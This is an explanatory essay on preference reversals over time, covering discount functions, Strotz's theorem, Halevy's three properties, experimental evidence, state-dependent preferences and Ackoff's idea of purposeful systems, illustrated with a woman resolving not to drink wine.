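# Preference reversals over time, the appearance of choosing one's purposes, and coherent utility functions

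## Preferences, utility functions and the question of time

A preference reversal over time occurs when an agent (a person, an animal, an organisation, a machine) ranks one option above another and later ranks the two the other way round, having learned nothing new about either. In a common example, a woman resolves in the morning not to drink that evening. At seven o'clock, with a bottle open on the table, she wants the wine more than she wants a clear head, although she has learned nothing new about wine or hangovers since the morning. She drinks it and regrets it the next day.

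Philosophers who write on temptation have a standard example of the same pattern. Bruxvoort (2023), in *Resolution and Resolve*, quotes it from the philosopher of action Michael Bratman. Ann likes beer with dinner and a book afterwards, and she knows that a second beer will spoil the book. Before dinner she prefers one beer and the book. After the first beer she prefers, for a short while, a second beer to the book, and this preference does not feel to her like a compulsion. If it did, one could attribute the second beer to a craving rather than to Ann's choice.

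It is hard to establish how often people drink after resolving not to. Merrill, Peterson and colleagues (2025), in *Protective behavioral strategies and planned drinking relate to high intensity drinking*, followed 203 heavy-drinking young adults for four weeks and asked them each day whether they intended to drink. Participants had planned to drink on 51.6% of the days when they drank. But the researchers coded neutral answers as "unplanned", so the remaining days include those when people had no plan either way as well as those when they had planned not to drink.

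The woman's purpose could be described as either sobriety or drinking the wine. Her regret suggests it was sobriety, as does the fact that she preferred sobriety both before and after. Some philosophers would add that people have preferences about their own preferences. A smoker, for example, may prefer not to prefer smoking. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) reports the view that a preference is open to criticism when it conflicts with a higher-order preference of this kind. But the woman acted on her preference for the wine, so anyone who infers purposes from conduct will conclude that her purpose was to drink it.

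Whether she chose her purpose is a separate question. At seven both courses seemed open to her, and she felt that she settled on one. A neighbour who watched for a year and saw dry evenings and wet ones in no obvious order might conclude that she decides afresh each day what to live for. Her behaviour shows an apparent choice of ends, in that she seems to select which purpose to pursue, whether or not she does.

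### Preference, choice and goal

A preference is a subjective comparison in which an agent ranks X above Y. Wanting wine more than a clear head is a preference, but simply wanting wine is not. The things compared need full descriptions. Hausman, in *Rationality, Preferences, and Utility Theory*, remarks that he has no preference between "a cup of coffee" and "a bottle of beer" until someone specifies the time of day, the meal and the weather. A man who drinks coffee at breakfast and beer on a hot afternoon has therefore not reversed his preferences. All day, he prefers coffee for breakfast and beer for the afternoon. The woman's two rankings, by contrast, concern the same evening.

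"Choice" can mean either deliberation or the action that ends it. Economists mean the action, and they take it to depend on what is physically possible, what the agent believes and what the agent prefers. So a choice is imperfect evidence of a preference. A shopper who leaves with a banana may prefer bread but have found none, or may not have known that the shop had any.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* illustrates the difference between acts and outcomes with an umbrella. The acts are carrying it or leaving it at home, and the outcomes are ending up dry and unencumbered, dry with an umbrella to carry, or wet. A goal is an outcome that the agent acts to bring about. An agent counts as goal-seeking when an observer can predict its behaviour well by supposing that it has a goal.

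In the economists' model, as Hausman sets it out, an agent's preferences are known and settled before it acts, and they change only infrequently. The agent takes the option it ranks highest among those it believes it can have. The model has no step in which the agent chooses its ranking.

### How a ranking becomes numbers

A utility function assigns a number to each outcome, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent prefers. Suppose the woman has three options for the evening: no wine, one glass, or the whole bottle. At breakfast she ranks them in that order, and at seven o'clock she ranks them in the opposite order.

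| Option for this evening | Breakfast ranking | Breakfast ranking, other numbers | Seven o'clock ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| No wine | 3 | 300 | 1 |
| One glass | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| The bottle | 1 | −50 | 3 |

The two breakfast columns look very different but represent the same preferences. Hausman shows why with an example in which Jill writes her options on lined paper, with better ones on higher lines and ties on the same line. She then numbers the lines however she likes, as long as the numbers rise up the page. Every such numbering is a utility function for Jill. The method requires her preferences to be complete and transitive, and for a finite list of options these two conditions are enough. Completeness means that for any two options she prefers one or is indifferent, so every option has a line. Transitivity means that if she prefers X to Y and Y to Z, she prefers X to Z, so no option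 belongs on two lines.

Utility in this sense is a position in a ranking. Saying that the woman drank because the bottle had a utility of 3 only repeats that she ranked it highest.

When outcomes are uncertain, the sizes of the utilities matter as well as their order, because the agent compares acts by expected utility, the average of the outcomes' utilities weighted by their probabilities. Strohmaier and Messerli (2023), in *Preference Change*, give the example of someone deciding whether to apply to a university, with a 40% chance of getting in. Applying and succeeding has utility 20, applying and failing has −10, and not applying has 0. The expected utility of applying is 0.4 × 20 + 0.6 × (−10) = 2, so applying is better. If success had utility 11 instead, the order of the three outcomes would be the same, but the expected utility of applying would be −1.6, so not applying would be better.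 This change in utility would make no difference if the agent were choosing among certain outcomes. The axioms of expected utility state the conditions under which an agent's preferences among gambles determine such numbers.

The last column of the table adds time. The woman's preferences at seven have a utility function, just as her breakfast preferences do. But no single numbering of these three options gives both rankings, because "no wine" would need a number both higher and lower than "the bottle".

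### Three claims about having a utility function

People who say that an agent "has a utility function" may be making any of three claims.

On the weakest reading, one utility function describes what the agent does, regardless of what, if anything, goes on inside it. This suits economists who hold that preferences only summarise patterns of choice. Paul Samuelson began that programme in 1938, when he proposed to define preference by choice and drop mental states.

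Another claim is that, at each moment, some utility function fits the agent's preferences, though it may be a different function an hour later.

The most demanding claim is that one lasting set of aims drives the agent. This requires preferences to be causes, which Strohmaier and Messerli argue is true of preferences in general. They hold that a state of Rory's nervous system leads her to put on David Bowie instead of the Backstreet Boys, and that "she prefers Bowie" could not explain her listening habits if it merely redescribed them. They are more cautious about the numbers in a utility function, which may be real degrees of wanting or just a convenient shorthand for the ranking. Their view also does not imply that aims last, since a preference can cause an action and be gone by the next morning.

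Functionalism lies between the behavioural and the mental readings of preference. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, functionalists identify a preference by its role in producing behaviour, and count it as real to the extent that the best theory of that behaviour requires it. On this view, a machine could have preferences in the full sense. Those who insist that preferences are states of mind deny that machines, plants and institutions have them, but grant that such things may behave as if they chose from a ranking.

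An argument that establishes one of the three claims about an agent like the woman with the wine may leave the other two open. Some utility function fits her preferences at breakfast, and some utility function fits them at seven, so the claim about single moments holds. The claim about one lasting set of aims looks doubtful, since in the evening she acts on a different aim from the one she held in the morning. The claim about behaviour depends on what the observer has recorded. To someone who sees only her evenings, she appears to like wine, and one function easily fits that. Someone who also sees her hand the corkscrew to a neighbour at breakfast has to fit two acts that seem to serve opposite aims.

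### Coherence, and what a reversal is not

An agent is coherent at a time if a single utility function can represent its preferences at that moment. It is coherent over time if it ranks dated outcomes, such as wine on this particular Friday, the same way at every moment. The woman is coherent at breakfast and at seven, but not over time. She is also time-inconsistent, which means that she later prefers something other than the plan she earlier favoured, although nothing unforeseen has happened. This pattern can repeat for decades. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) describes a person who always plans to save for retirement but, as each chance to save comes near, prefers one more small indulgence first.

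Conversely, a person's preferences can stay the same over time even though no utility function represents them at any moment. In the same entry, Jay ranks three jobs. Job A is very stimulating and badly paid, B is middling on both counts, and C is dull and very well paid. He prefers A to B and B to C, because in each case the gap in pay is too small to give up the more interesting work. But the gap in pay between A and C is large enough that he prefers C. No utility function can represent this cycle, because A's utility would have to exceed B's, B's exceed C's, and C's exceed A's. Jay may have these same preferences every day of his life, in which case they conflict with one another at each moment but never reverse over time.

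Preference changes that come from learning are a different case. A shopper who prefers fluoride toothpaste because she believes that fluoride prevents cavities may well switch brands if she stops believing it. Her ranking of toothpastes has changed to fit her new belief, but her goal is still to have healthy teeth.

The philosopher Richard Holton, whom Bruxvoort discusses, argues that temptation often works by "judgment shift", in which a person tempted to drink, for example, comes to judge that drinking really is the better option. Bruxvoort adds that a tempting desire appears to the person as a set of reasons. If they are right, a person in the middle of a reversal may feel that she has reconsidered and noticed something new, when she has only changed how much weight she gives to the old considerations. A rival description of such cases is weakness of will, in which the drinker still thinks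 abstaining is better and acts against her own judgment. Someone who takes preferences to be states of mind can distinguish the two, at least in principle, but someone who defines preference by choice cannot.

A lasting change of taste is the case most similar to a preference reversal over time. Suppose a man tires of his favourite mustard and comes to prefer another brand. His ranking has changed without his learning anything new, so he fits the literal definition of a reversal. But his new ranking lasts, and it does not depend on how soon he will eat. In the reversals discussed here, the ranking changes as one of the options comes close, and often changes back once the moment has passed.

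Apples are a cleaner example than wine, because drinking the first glass changes the drinker, so time is not the only difference. Suppose a person prefers one apple today to two tomorrow, and also prefers two apples in 51 days to one in 50. These preferences don't contradict each other, because they concern four different options. But if she still prefers one apple today to two tomorrow when day 50 arrives, she will take the single apple, reversing her earlier preference for two.

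Some economists have doubted that tastes change. George Stigler and Gary Becker argued in 1977 that stable tastes shared by everyone can explain even addiction. In their model, the heroin user wants a commodity called euphoria, and each dose makes future euphoria more costly to produce. If his demand hardly falls as the cost rises, he uses more and more heroin without his tastes changing. Strohmaier and Messerli accept that such models can be built, but they don't think we should always believe them. On their view, preferences reside in the nervous system, which heroin acts on directly, so it would be surprising if heroin changed none of them. The assumptions that keep tastes constant can also be as arbitrary as the changes of taste they replace. Strohmaier and Messerli's position seems the stronger one, though it also gives reason not to posit a new preference whenever behaviour is puzzling.

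### Three questions

The first of three questions about preference reversals is whether they explain why agents appear to choose their purposes. An example from Elijah Millgram, cited in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives some reason to look for an explanation other than real choice. Millgram imagines a car salesman who makes himself like the useless extras he has to sell. When he loses the job and the dealer offers him a car with all of them, he remembers how he came to like them and does not act on that liking. Millgram concludes that the liking was never a genuine desire. If people cannot adopt preferences at will, ends that shift over time might account for at least part of what looks like choosing them.

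Critics define a coherence theorem as one proving that any agent that can't be represented as maximizing expected utility is liable to pursue dominated strategies, meaning ones that are worse than some available alternative however things turn out. The woman's preferences reverse between breakfast and seven, but they are coherent at each time. Whether such a theorem would count against her depends on whether it concerns preferences at one moment or across several.

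The remaining question is whether an agent whose preferences reverse over time still counts as goal-seeking. The neighbour who knows the woman well can predict much of her behaviour by supposing that until about seven she wants to stay sober, and after that she wants wine. It is not obvious whether he is describing one goal-seeking agent, two that take turns, or a regular pattern of behaviour that can be explained without goals.

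## How preferences reverse as time passes

An agent's ranking of two options can reverse over time even if its tastes and beliefs don't change. This can happen when the agent discounts later rewards, meaning it gives them less weight than earlier ones, and the relative weights shift as the rewards come closer. A discount function gives a reward's weight at each delay. If the weight at two days is 0.5, a reward two days away counts for half as much as the same reward now.

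### Three discount functions

Suppose an agent can have 60 units of something on day 10 or 100 units on day 12. Researchers call the 60 the smaller-sooner reward and the 100 the larger-later reward. To compare them on a given day, the agent multiplies each amount by the weight for its remaining delay.

Economists usually give the weights an exponential form:

V = A × δᴰ

V is the value of the reward when it is evaluated, A is its amount, D is the delay in days, and δ (delta) is the share of its value the reward keeps after each day of delay. With δ = 0.9, the reward loses a tenth of its remaining value each day. Callender, in *The Normative Standard for Future Discounting*, traces the model to a 1937 paper by the economist Paul Samuelson, who stressed how arbitrary many of its assumptions were and denied that it had any bearing on welfare.

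Psychologists more often use a hyperbolic form, which James Mazur proposed in 1987:

V = A / (1 + kD)

The constant k sets how steeply value falls with delay. *Four days later in Cincinnati* (Read, Frederick and Airoldi, 2012) explains that under hyperbolic discounting, each further unit of delay removes a smaller proportion of the value than the one before. With k = 0.5, the first day of delay removes a third of the value, the second removes a quarter of what is left, and the eleventh removes about 8% of what is left by then. An agent with this k values the two rewards as follows.

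| Day of evaluation | 60 on day 10 | 100 on day 12 | Preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 / 6 = 10 | 100 / 7 = 14.3 | 100 |
| 5 | 60 / 3.5 = 17.1 | 100 / 4.5 = 22.2 | 100 |
| 8 | 60 / 2 = 30 | 100 / 3 = 33.3 | 100 |
| 9 | 60 / 1.5 = 40 | 100 / 2.5 = 40 | neither |
| 10 | 60 / 1 = 60 | 100 / 2 = 50 | 60 |

For eight days the agent prefers to wait for the 100. On day 9 it values the two rewards equally, and on day 10 it takes the 60. The 100 always arrives two days after the 60, so the agent prefers it only when those two extra days reduce a reward's value by less than 40%. The reduction is a seventh when judged from day 0 and half when judged from day 10.

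For an exponential agent, a two-day delay always reduces a reward's value by the same proportion. With δ = 0.9 a reward keeps 81% of its value over two days, so the agent prefers the 100 on day 0 (28.2 against 20.9) and still prefers it on day 10 (81 against 60). With δ = 0.7 a reward keeps only 49%, so the agent is very impatient, but its preference doesn't change either. It prefers the 60 on both day 0 (1.7 against 1.4) and day 10 (60 against 49).

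The quasi-hyperbolic form, which David Laibson popularised in economics in 1997, adds a single penalty for not being immediate. An immediate reward is worth its full amount A, and any delayed reward is worth

V = β × δᴰ × A

where β (beta) is at most 1 and applies once, however long the delay. If β is 1, this is ordinary exponential discounting. With β = 0.5 and δ = 0.95, the agent still clearly prefers the 100 on day 9, by 42.9 to 28.5. On day 10 the 60 escapes the penalty and the 100 does not, so the 60 wins by 60 to 45.1. The hyperbolic agent's preference for waiting weakens gradually, whereas this agent switches abruptly when the smaller reward becomes available. The formula leaves open how long "immediate" lasts, and this matters for experiments that pay people within a day or within an hour.

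A hyperbolic agent reverses its preference only for some pairs of rewards. With k = 0.5, it reverses between day 0 and day 10 only if the later reward is between 70 and 120. If the later reward is below 70, the agent prefers the 60 from day 0 onwards, and if it is above 120, the agent waits for it.

### Strotz's theorem

In *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, the economist Robert Strotz (1955) asked whether a person who is free to revise a plan will carry it out when everything happens as expected. He imagined someone who has a fixed stock of goods to consume over a period and chooses the schedule with the greatest total weighted utility.

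Strotz noted that the weight on a future pleasure might depend on how far off it is or on its calendar date. A man may look forward to champagne on September 26 because the day is near or because it is his birthday. The weight changes every day if it depends on the delay, but stays the same if it depends only on the date. Strotz therefore let the discount weight depend on delay alone and included any effect of the date in the utility of the champagne.

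Under the person's best schedule, the extra satisfaction from consuming a little more on a given date, multiplied by that date's weight, is the same for all dates. Otherwise, he could gain by moving some consumption from one date to another. When he reconsiders the plan later, all the delays have become shorter. The old schedule is still best only if the weights of the remaining dates are in the same ratio as before. In Strotz's example, someone in 1956 who divides consumption between 1957 and 1958 will confirm the division in 1957 only if the relative importance of the two years is still the same.

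The weights must therefore be exponential. Let λ(D) be the weight at delay D, with λ(0) = 1. For a plan to survive every reconsideration, an extra delay of s days must multiply the weight by the same factor whatever the original delay, so λ(D + s) / λ(D) must be the same for every D. When D is 0 this ratio is λ(s), so λ(D + s) = λ(D) × λ(s) for every D. Each added day therefore multiplies the weight by the same constant, δ, which gives λ(D) = δᴰ. With any other weights, some plan will later look wrong to the person who made it, even though he discounts by the same rule throughout.

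Strotz supposed that most people are "born" with weights that favour the near future too heavily for consistent planning, and that upbringing teaches them to plan as if they discounted exponentially. He offered everyday signs of this inborn tendency, such as the United States Army's practice of giving volunteers a furlough that began on the day they enlisted, which appealed to men who wanted the security of army life, but not immediately. The theorem does not depend on Strotz's conjecture about birth and upbringing. It also does not settle what a person who foresees his own change of mind will do, since he may restrict his later options or adopt only plans that he expects to keep.

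### Stationarity, time invariance and time consistency

Strotz's argument assumes that the person applies the same discount function every time he reconsiders. Halevy (2015) made this assumption explicit in *Time Consistency* by defining three properties that economists had tended to treat as one. They are easiest to understand as comparisons between three choices.

| Name of choice | When the agent makes it | Options | Hyperbolic agent, k = 0.5 |
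|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate | Day 0 | 60 today or 100 in two days | 60 |
| Advance | Day 0 | 60 on day 10 or 100 on day 12 | 100 |
| Final | Day 10 | 60 today or 100 in two days | 60 |

Preferences are stationary if the immediate and advance choices agree, so that delaying both rewards equally makes no difference. They are time invariant if the immediate and final choices agree, so that the choice between rewards at given delays doesn't depend on the calendar date. They are time consistent if the advance and final choices agree, so that the agent ranks the same dated rewards the same way on both decision dates. Halevy's definitions require this agreement for all amounts, dates and delays.

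Any two of these properties imply the third. If the immediate choice agrees with both the advance choice and the final choice, then the advance and final choices agree with each other, and the same reasoning works for the other two pairs of properties. The hyperbolic agent is time invariant, because its formula never changes, but it is not stationary, so it cannot be time consistent.

Only a failure of time consistency is a preference reversal in the sense used here. A failure of stationarity, as in the example of the apples, concerns preferences held at one moment. It leads to a reversal if preferences are time invariant, but often they are not. Read and colleagues describe a teenager whose girlfriend has a birthday in three weeks. He prefers $100 now to $110 in four weeks because he needs to buy a present, but he prefers $110 in 30 weeks to $100 in 26. After 26 weeks, when the birthday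 is long over, he can still prefer to wait for the $110. His preferences are then time consistent but not stationary. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, who gives a similar example about wine on a particular day, finds time consistency intuitively appealing and stationarity not at all appealing.

### Why most experiments do not observe a reversal

George Ainslie, who coined the term "hyperbolic discounting", wrote in 2005 that it is how "all vertebrates devalue delayed events", and the economist Robert Frank attributed it to the hard-wiring of most animal nervous systems. Read and colleagues quote both claims and doubt that impatience is more basic than patience.

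Much of the evidence from people comes from experiments that vary the delay before both rewards. In one experiment in 1995, Gideon Keren and Peter Roelofsma asked people to choose between a smaller sum and a larger sum that would come four weeks after it. When the smaller sum was available at once, 82% preferred it. When it was 26 weeks away, 37% did.

This resembles the pattern in the hyperbolic table, but Keren and Roelofsma did not observe anyone changing their mind. They compared immediate choices with advance choices, all collected at a single point in time, and did not collect final choices. Most studies of hyperbolic discounting have had this design. Read and colleagues point out that such studies test stationarity, and that researchers have widely assumed the corresponding reversals would follow.

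Uncertainty about hazards can make preferences reverse even if an agent does not discount at all. Suppose such an agent worries that an offer may lapse before it pays out, and thinks the offer's chance of surviving each day is equally likely to be 90% or 50%. A reward two days away then has a (0.81 + 0.25) / 2 = 53% chance of arriving, so the agent prefers 60 today to 100 in two days. If the same rewards are due on days 10 and 12, their expected amounts are 10.5 and 14.1, so the agent prefers the 100. The hyperbolic agent makes the same choices in both cases.

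On day 10, however, this agent sticks to its plan. An offer that has lasted ten days is almost certainly the durable kind, so the 100 now has an expected value of about 81, well above 60. The plan already allowed for what the agent has learned, because the agent only ever expected to collect a reward if the offer survived. Peter Sozou and Omar Azfar worked out models of this kind in the late 1990s. Read and colleagues illustrate them with a choice between cash today and post-dated cheques. Someone who doubts the cheques are good will prefer the cash, but between two doubtful cheques may as well pick the larger.

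With the same numbers, a group reaches a different result. Suppose two business partners each discount exponentially, one with δ = 0.9 and the other with δ = 0.5, and the firm averages their valuations. On day 0 the firm prefers the 100, by 14.1 to 10.5. On day 10 it prefers the 60, by 60 to 53, although the patient partner has always wanted the 100 and the impatient partner the 60. The firm still weights the partners equally on day 10, whereas the agent facing a hazard had by then almost ruled out the 50% case. Millner (2018) points out that a group can choose consistently if it gives up time invariance. The firm could do this if on day 0 it set a weight for each calendar date and then kept to those weights.

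### Experiments that ask the same people twice

To observe a reversal, researchers have to offer the same people the same choice again when the smaller reward is due. In 1983, Ainslie and Varda Haendel asked 23 patients in a substance-abuse programme to choose between a sum of money on Friday and 25% more the following Monday, first several days ahead and again on the Friday. Serdar Sayman and Ayse Öncüler used nearly the same design with 38 business students in a study published in 2009. In 1998, Daniel Read and Barbara van Leeuwen asked people to choose between fruit and junk food a week ahead, then let them choose again just before they received the snack.

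Read and colleagues ran two further experiments in which people answered alone, by email, and had no reason to think that their first answers were provisional. In the first, 128 people chose on four consecutive Tuesdays between sums such as £20 and £21 a week later. In the second, 201 people chose between a $20 gift certificate in three weeks and a $21 certificate in five weeks. Three weeks later they were unexpectedly allowed to choose again, with the $20 certificate now available within the hour.

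The table gives the number of changes of mind in each direction, as Read and colleagues report them. Some people contributed more than one.

| Study | Rewards | Switches to the sooner reward or junk food | Switches to the later reward or fruit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ainslie and Haendel | Money | 26 | 4 |
| Sayman and Öncüler | Money | 29 | 66 |
| Read and van Leeuwen | Snacks | 70 | 5 |
| Read and colleagues, first experiment | Money or gift certificates | 44 | 42 |
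| Read and colleagues, second experiment | Gift certificates | 19 | 20 |

Hyperbolic discounting predicts that the numbers in the first column should be clearly larger than those in the second, and they are in two of the five studies. Read and colleagues suspect that conversations among participants explain why the two older studies with money had opposite results. The patients saw one another daily and may have encouraged each other to have cash for the weekend, while the business students may have talked each other into taking the larger sum. Read and colleagues also note that the patients' first choices were not binding, so some patients may have given them little thought.

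The first email experiment included both kinds of test. In the first week, 47% chose the smaller sum when it was immediate, compared with 38% or 39% when it was one or more weeks away. So, as in most one-session studies, these choices were not stationary. But when the later dates arrived, the same people were no more likely to choose the smaller sum than they had been in advance.

Many people changed their answers, in both directions about equally, which counts against the objection that they simply remembered their first answers and repeated them. A better objection is that nobody consumes a gift certificate within an hour of receiving it, so these experiments may not test immediate gratification. Read and colleagues cite research that found similar neural responses to immediate gift certificates and immediate primary rewards, such as food or drink. This helps their case somewhat, but does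 not show that a $20 certificate tempts people the way an open bottle of wine does. Their results count strongly against a general tendency to reverse preferences over small sums of money, but are weaker evidence about food, drink or drugs.

Halevy went further by collecting all three choices from each person. Students at the University of British Columbia chose between $100 and an amount from $99 to $110 paid a week later. They chose once with the $100 paid immediately and once with it due in four weeks, and four weeks later they chose again. A random draw decided which choices counted, so that each student could earn real money. In a second experiment, with a five-week gap, students did not know in advance that they would choose again. For each of the three choices, Halevy recorded the later amount at which the student switched from the $100 to waiting, and then checked which of these amounts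 were equal.

| Properties that the student's choices satisfied | Main experiment (117 students) | Second experiment (59 students) |
|---|---|---|
| All three | 41 | 22 |
| Time invariance only | 12 | 6 |
| Stationarity only | 25 | 12 |
| Time consistency only | 15 | 3 |
| None | 24 | 16 |

The table has no row for students with exactly two of the properties, because any two imply the third. In the main experiment, 56 of the 117 students (48%) were time consistent. The share rises to almost 60% if differences of a dollar count as agreement. The standard hyperbolic account requires students to be time invariant and more impatient about immediate money than about later money. Only 3 of the 117 students met both conditions, and only 5 of the 59 in the second experiment did.

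More students were stationary but still inconsistent. A one-session study would have classed them as consistent planners, though their choices changed between the two dates. Of the 61 inconsistent students in the main experiment, 37 became more impatient when the money was close, which is not reliably different from half. Lack of cash may explain some of these shifts. In at least one of their immediate choices, 18 of the 37 refused to wait for any amount on offer, as someone short of money might.

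A 2017 study in rural Nigeria by Wendy Janssens and colleagues, which Callender summarises, found a similar pattern. Of the people who made choices at two dates, 43.4% were time inconsistent, but violations of time invariance were more common than those of either other property. People who were inconsistent despite having stationary preferences tended to be under financial strain, and some of them had lost income they had counted on. A person who takes the money early because her income has collapsed has learned something new, so she has not reversed her preferences in the sense used here.

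Researchers disagree about whether choices about money are a fair test of preference reversals. Halevy reports that Ned Augenblick and colleagues found time inconsistency when people allocated unpleasant work between dates but not when they allocated money. Halevy suspects that the experiment's design caused the difference, because people made their first decisions about work in a laboratory and their later ones online. If the finding holds, it would fit the idea that reversals concern the timing of experiences, and that experiments with payments mostly fail to detect them.

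### Hunger, craving and other passing states

The snack study produced by far the most lopsided result, but the result has other possible explanations besides hyperbolic discounting. Hyperbolic discounting would explain the switches only if junk food gives more pleasure at once and fruit gives more benefit later, which Read and colleagues call an assumption. They give the example of a diner who always books a table at a Thai restaurant and then eats at a Greek one. Without evidence that the benefits of Greek food come sooner, calling his habit "hyperbolic discounting" would not explain it.

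A better-known case, which researchers have often cited as hyperbolic discounting, turned out to involve learning. In 1984 Jay Christensen-Szalanski found that many women who had planned to give birth without anaesthesia asked for it once labour became painful. Almost all of those who changed their minds were first-time mothers, who may not have known how painful labour would be. Women who had given birth before mostly kept to their plans.

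Preferences may also depend on the agent's bodily or emotional state rather than on delay. Krügel and Uhl (2023), in *The behavioral economics of dynamically inconsistent behavior*, contrast such state-dependent preferences with a bias toward the present. They describe a study by Michael Sayette and colleagues in which smokers named the smallest payment they would accept to delay a cigarette by five minutes at a future session, when they would be craving one. Those who first named a price just after smoking as usual revised it more at the session than those who were already craving a cigarette. The weather can have similar effects. The colder the day on which people ordered winter clothing from a catalogue, the more likely they were to send it back.

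One explanation is that people project their current state onto the future. In *The Behavioral Economics of Intrapersonal Conflict*, Krügel and Uhl (2021) set out a formula for this by George Loewenstein and colleagues. The value a person predicts for a future option is

(1 − α) × its value in the future state + α × its value in the present state

where α (alpha) runs from 0, for a perfect prediction, to 1, for someone who expects to feel just as she does now. Suppose that when full she values chocolate at 2 and an apple at 5, and when hungry she values chocolate at 10 and the apple at 6. If α is 0.7 and she plans on a full stomach for a hungry afternoon, she predicts 4.4 for the chocolate and 5.3 for the apple. She orders the apple, and when the afternoon comes she wants the chocolate. She has not discounted anything.

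In the snack study, some people were hungry both when they planned and when they chose again, and others were full both times. Changes in hunger cannot explain their switches, which still went mostly toward junk food, by 9 to 2 among the hungry and 23 to 1 among the full. The presence of the food may explain them. Read and colleagues give the example of frying bacon, whose smell makes people want it. Someone who could not smell the bacon might choose fruit even if both were ready, then switch to the bacon once he smelled it, even if it would now take longer. Outside experiments, food that people can smell is usually food they can soon eat, so the effect of the smell looks like an effect of time.

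Krügel and Uhl argue that present bias and state-dependence are very hard to tell apart in practice, because a person's state can't change without time passing and both may affect the same choice. When economists attribute a reversal to present bias, they usually treat the earlier preference as the person's true one and the later one as temptation. When they attribute it to a change of state, they treat the later preference as true and the earlier one as a bad forecast. Krügel and Uhl think economists should do neither. A person who orders fruit on a full stomach may know that she will want chocolate later and disagree in advance with that wish. They add that no study of state-dependent choice had ruled this out.

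### When a change of choice reveals inconsistency

Tastes can also vary at random. In the working-paper version of their study of reversals, Strack and Taubinsky (2021) describe someone who chooses in advance between a healthy snack and a tastier, less healthy one. On 80% of occasions she will prefer the unhealthy snack when the time comes, by 1 unit of utility. On the other 20% she will feel overly full and prefer the healthy snack by 5 units. She knows these odds but not which kind of occasion it will be. The healthy snack is better on average, by 0.2 × 5 − 0.8 × 1 = 0.2 units, so she orders it. If she can choose again just before eating, she switches to the unhealthy snack four times out of five.

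She is time consistent, even though her behaviour looks like weak resolve. Her advance ranking is the correct average of the utilities she will have later, and nobody could improve her plan without knowing how she will feel. So a strong tendency to revise in one direction, such as the one Read and van Leeuwen found, does not by itself show time inconsistency.

In *Dynamic Preference "Reversals" and Time Inconsistency*, Strack and Taubinsky (2026) prove their main result for single-peaked preferences. The options lie along a line, such as glasses of wine from none to many, and on either side of the agent's favourite, options get worse the further they are from it. With such preferences, observed choices rule out time consistency only if, for some pair of options, the later ranking is always the reverse of the earlier one.

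The reason is easiest to see with two options. Suppose a person plans on fruit but takes chocolate 99 times out of 100. An observer can still describe her as time consistent by assuming that her preference for fruit on the remaining occasion is more than 99 times as strong as her preference for chocolate on the others. Her choices show which snack she prefers each time but not by how much, so they cannot rule this out. If she takes chocolate every time, she never prefers fruit when she chooses, so no assignment of utilities can make her plan agree with her later preferences. When preferences are not single-peaked, other patterns can also rule out time consistency, even if no pair of options always reverses.

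It may be far-fetched that one piece of fruit matters 99 times as much as the usual difference, and an observer can reasonably reject the idea. But Strack and Taubinsky point out that the observer is then relying on an assumption about the person that the choices alone do not support. Such assumptions can decide the result. In one of their examples, an analyst who assumes that a person learns of each change in her tastes when it happens will conclude that she favours the present. If the analyst assumes that she learns of it one period ahead, the same data lead to the conclusion that she favours the future. In a model in the paper's supplement, people divide work between two dates, and their average revision depends on the sum of two terms, one for changes in how burdensome the work proves and one for β. The size of the average revision alone therefore does not determine β.

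Observing the same people repeatedly can help show how much of the variation in their revisions is random. If the variation arose because some people are consistently more biased toward the present than others, each person should revise their plans in much the same way each time. In recent data that Strack and Taubinsky examine, stable differences between people explain only a small part of the variation, which suggests that changing tastes or new information play a large part.

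They also show that researchers can measure inconsistency by pricing the options in something whose value to the person does not vary with the taste in question, such as money that arrives much later. Each morning, someone could ask the woman with the wine how much of next month's money she would give up to stay sober that evening, and then ask her again at seven. On some evenings she may want the wine so much that the figure is negative. If her tastes vary but she is time consistent, her morning price will equal the average of her evening prices, however often she ends up drinking.

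## Why a reversing agent looks as if it chooses its purposes

The neighbour who watches the woman with the wine may conclude that she decides each day what to live for. Whether his conclusion is justified depends on what counts as choosing an end, rather than choosing the means to an end one already has. The management scientist Russell Ackoff proposed a criterion that relies only on behaviour.

### Ackoff's classification of systems

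Ackoff (1971), in *Towards a System of Systems Concepts*, classified systems by how far their behaviour and its outcomes can vary. He first distinguished reactions from responses. A reaction has a sufficient cause, as when flicking a switch turns on a light. A response needs a stimulus, but the stimulus alone does not produce it, as when a person turns on a light because it is dark. In Ackoff's scheme, a system that only reacts has no choice about what it does.

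| Type of system | What it does | Ackoff's example |
|---|---|---|
| State-maintaining | Reacts in one way to each event, and the different reactions all produce the same state | A heating system with a thermostat; a compass |
| Goal-seeking | Can respond to the same event in different ways until it reaches one particular outcome | An electronic maze-solving rat; a system with an automatic pilot |
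| Multi-goal-seeking | Seeks different goals in different starting states, and the starting state determines the goal | A computer programmed to play tic-tac-toe and checkers |
| Purposive | Seeks several goals in this way, and the goals have a property in common | The same computer, since each of its goals is to win a game |
| Purposeful | Can pursue different goals in the same state | A human being |

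When the electronic rat runs into a wall, it turns right. If it can't go right, it tries left, and if that fails too, it goes back the way it came. It eventually solves any maze that has a solution, and if it has a memory, it can take the correct path next time. A thermostat cannot learn like this because it never has more than one option. The computer chooses its moves, but an outside instruction usually determines which game it plays.

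A purposeful system, by contrast, "can change its goals under constant conditions". Ackoff concluded that such a system selects its ends as well as its means, and so displays will. The following year, *On Purposeful Systems* (Ackoff and Emery, 1972) started from the concepts of mechanism and derived from them, in turn, function, choice, goal-seeking and purposefulness. If that derivation works, a mechanism behind an agent's changes of goal does not by itself show that the agent lacks purposes.

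### The deflationary argument

A deflationary argument explains an appearance by something more modest than the appearance suggests. For agents whose preferences reverse, it runs as follows.

1. An observer sees an agent pursue one end and later another, in what look like the same conditions.
2. The observer infers that the agent selects its ends.
3. An agent that follows a fixed rule for weighing rewards by their delay behaves in the same way without selecting its ends.
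4. Therefore the behaviour alone is no evidence that the agent selects its ends.

Suppose that every morning the agent in the 60-or-100 example names the reward it wants, and that it can change its answer until day 10. The observer knows the amounts and the dates but not the agent's discounting formula. The agent names the 100 up to day 8, has no preference on day 9 and takes the 60 on day 10. Nobody has altered the offer or told the agent anything new. The observer will conclude that the agent changed its goal under constant conditions and is therefore purposeful by Ackoff's criterion, even though the agent applied the same formula every morning.

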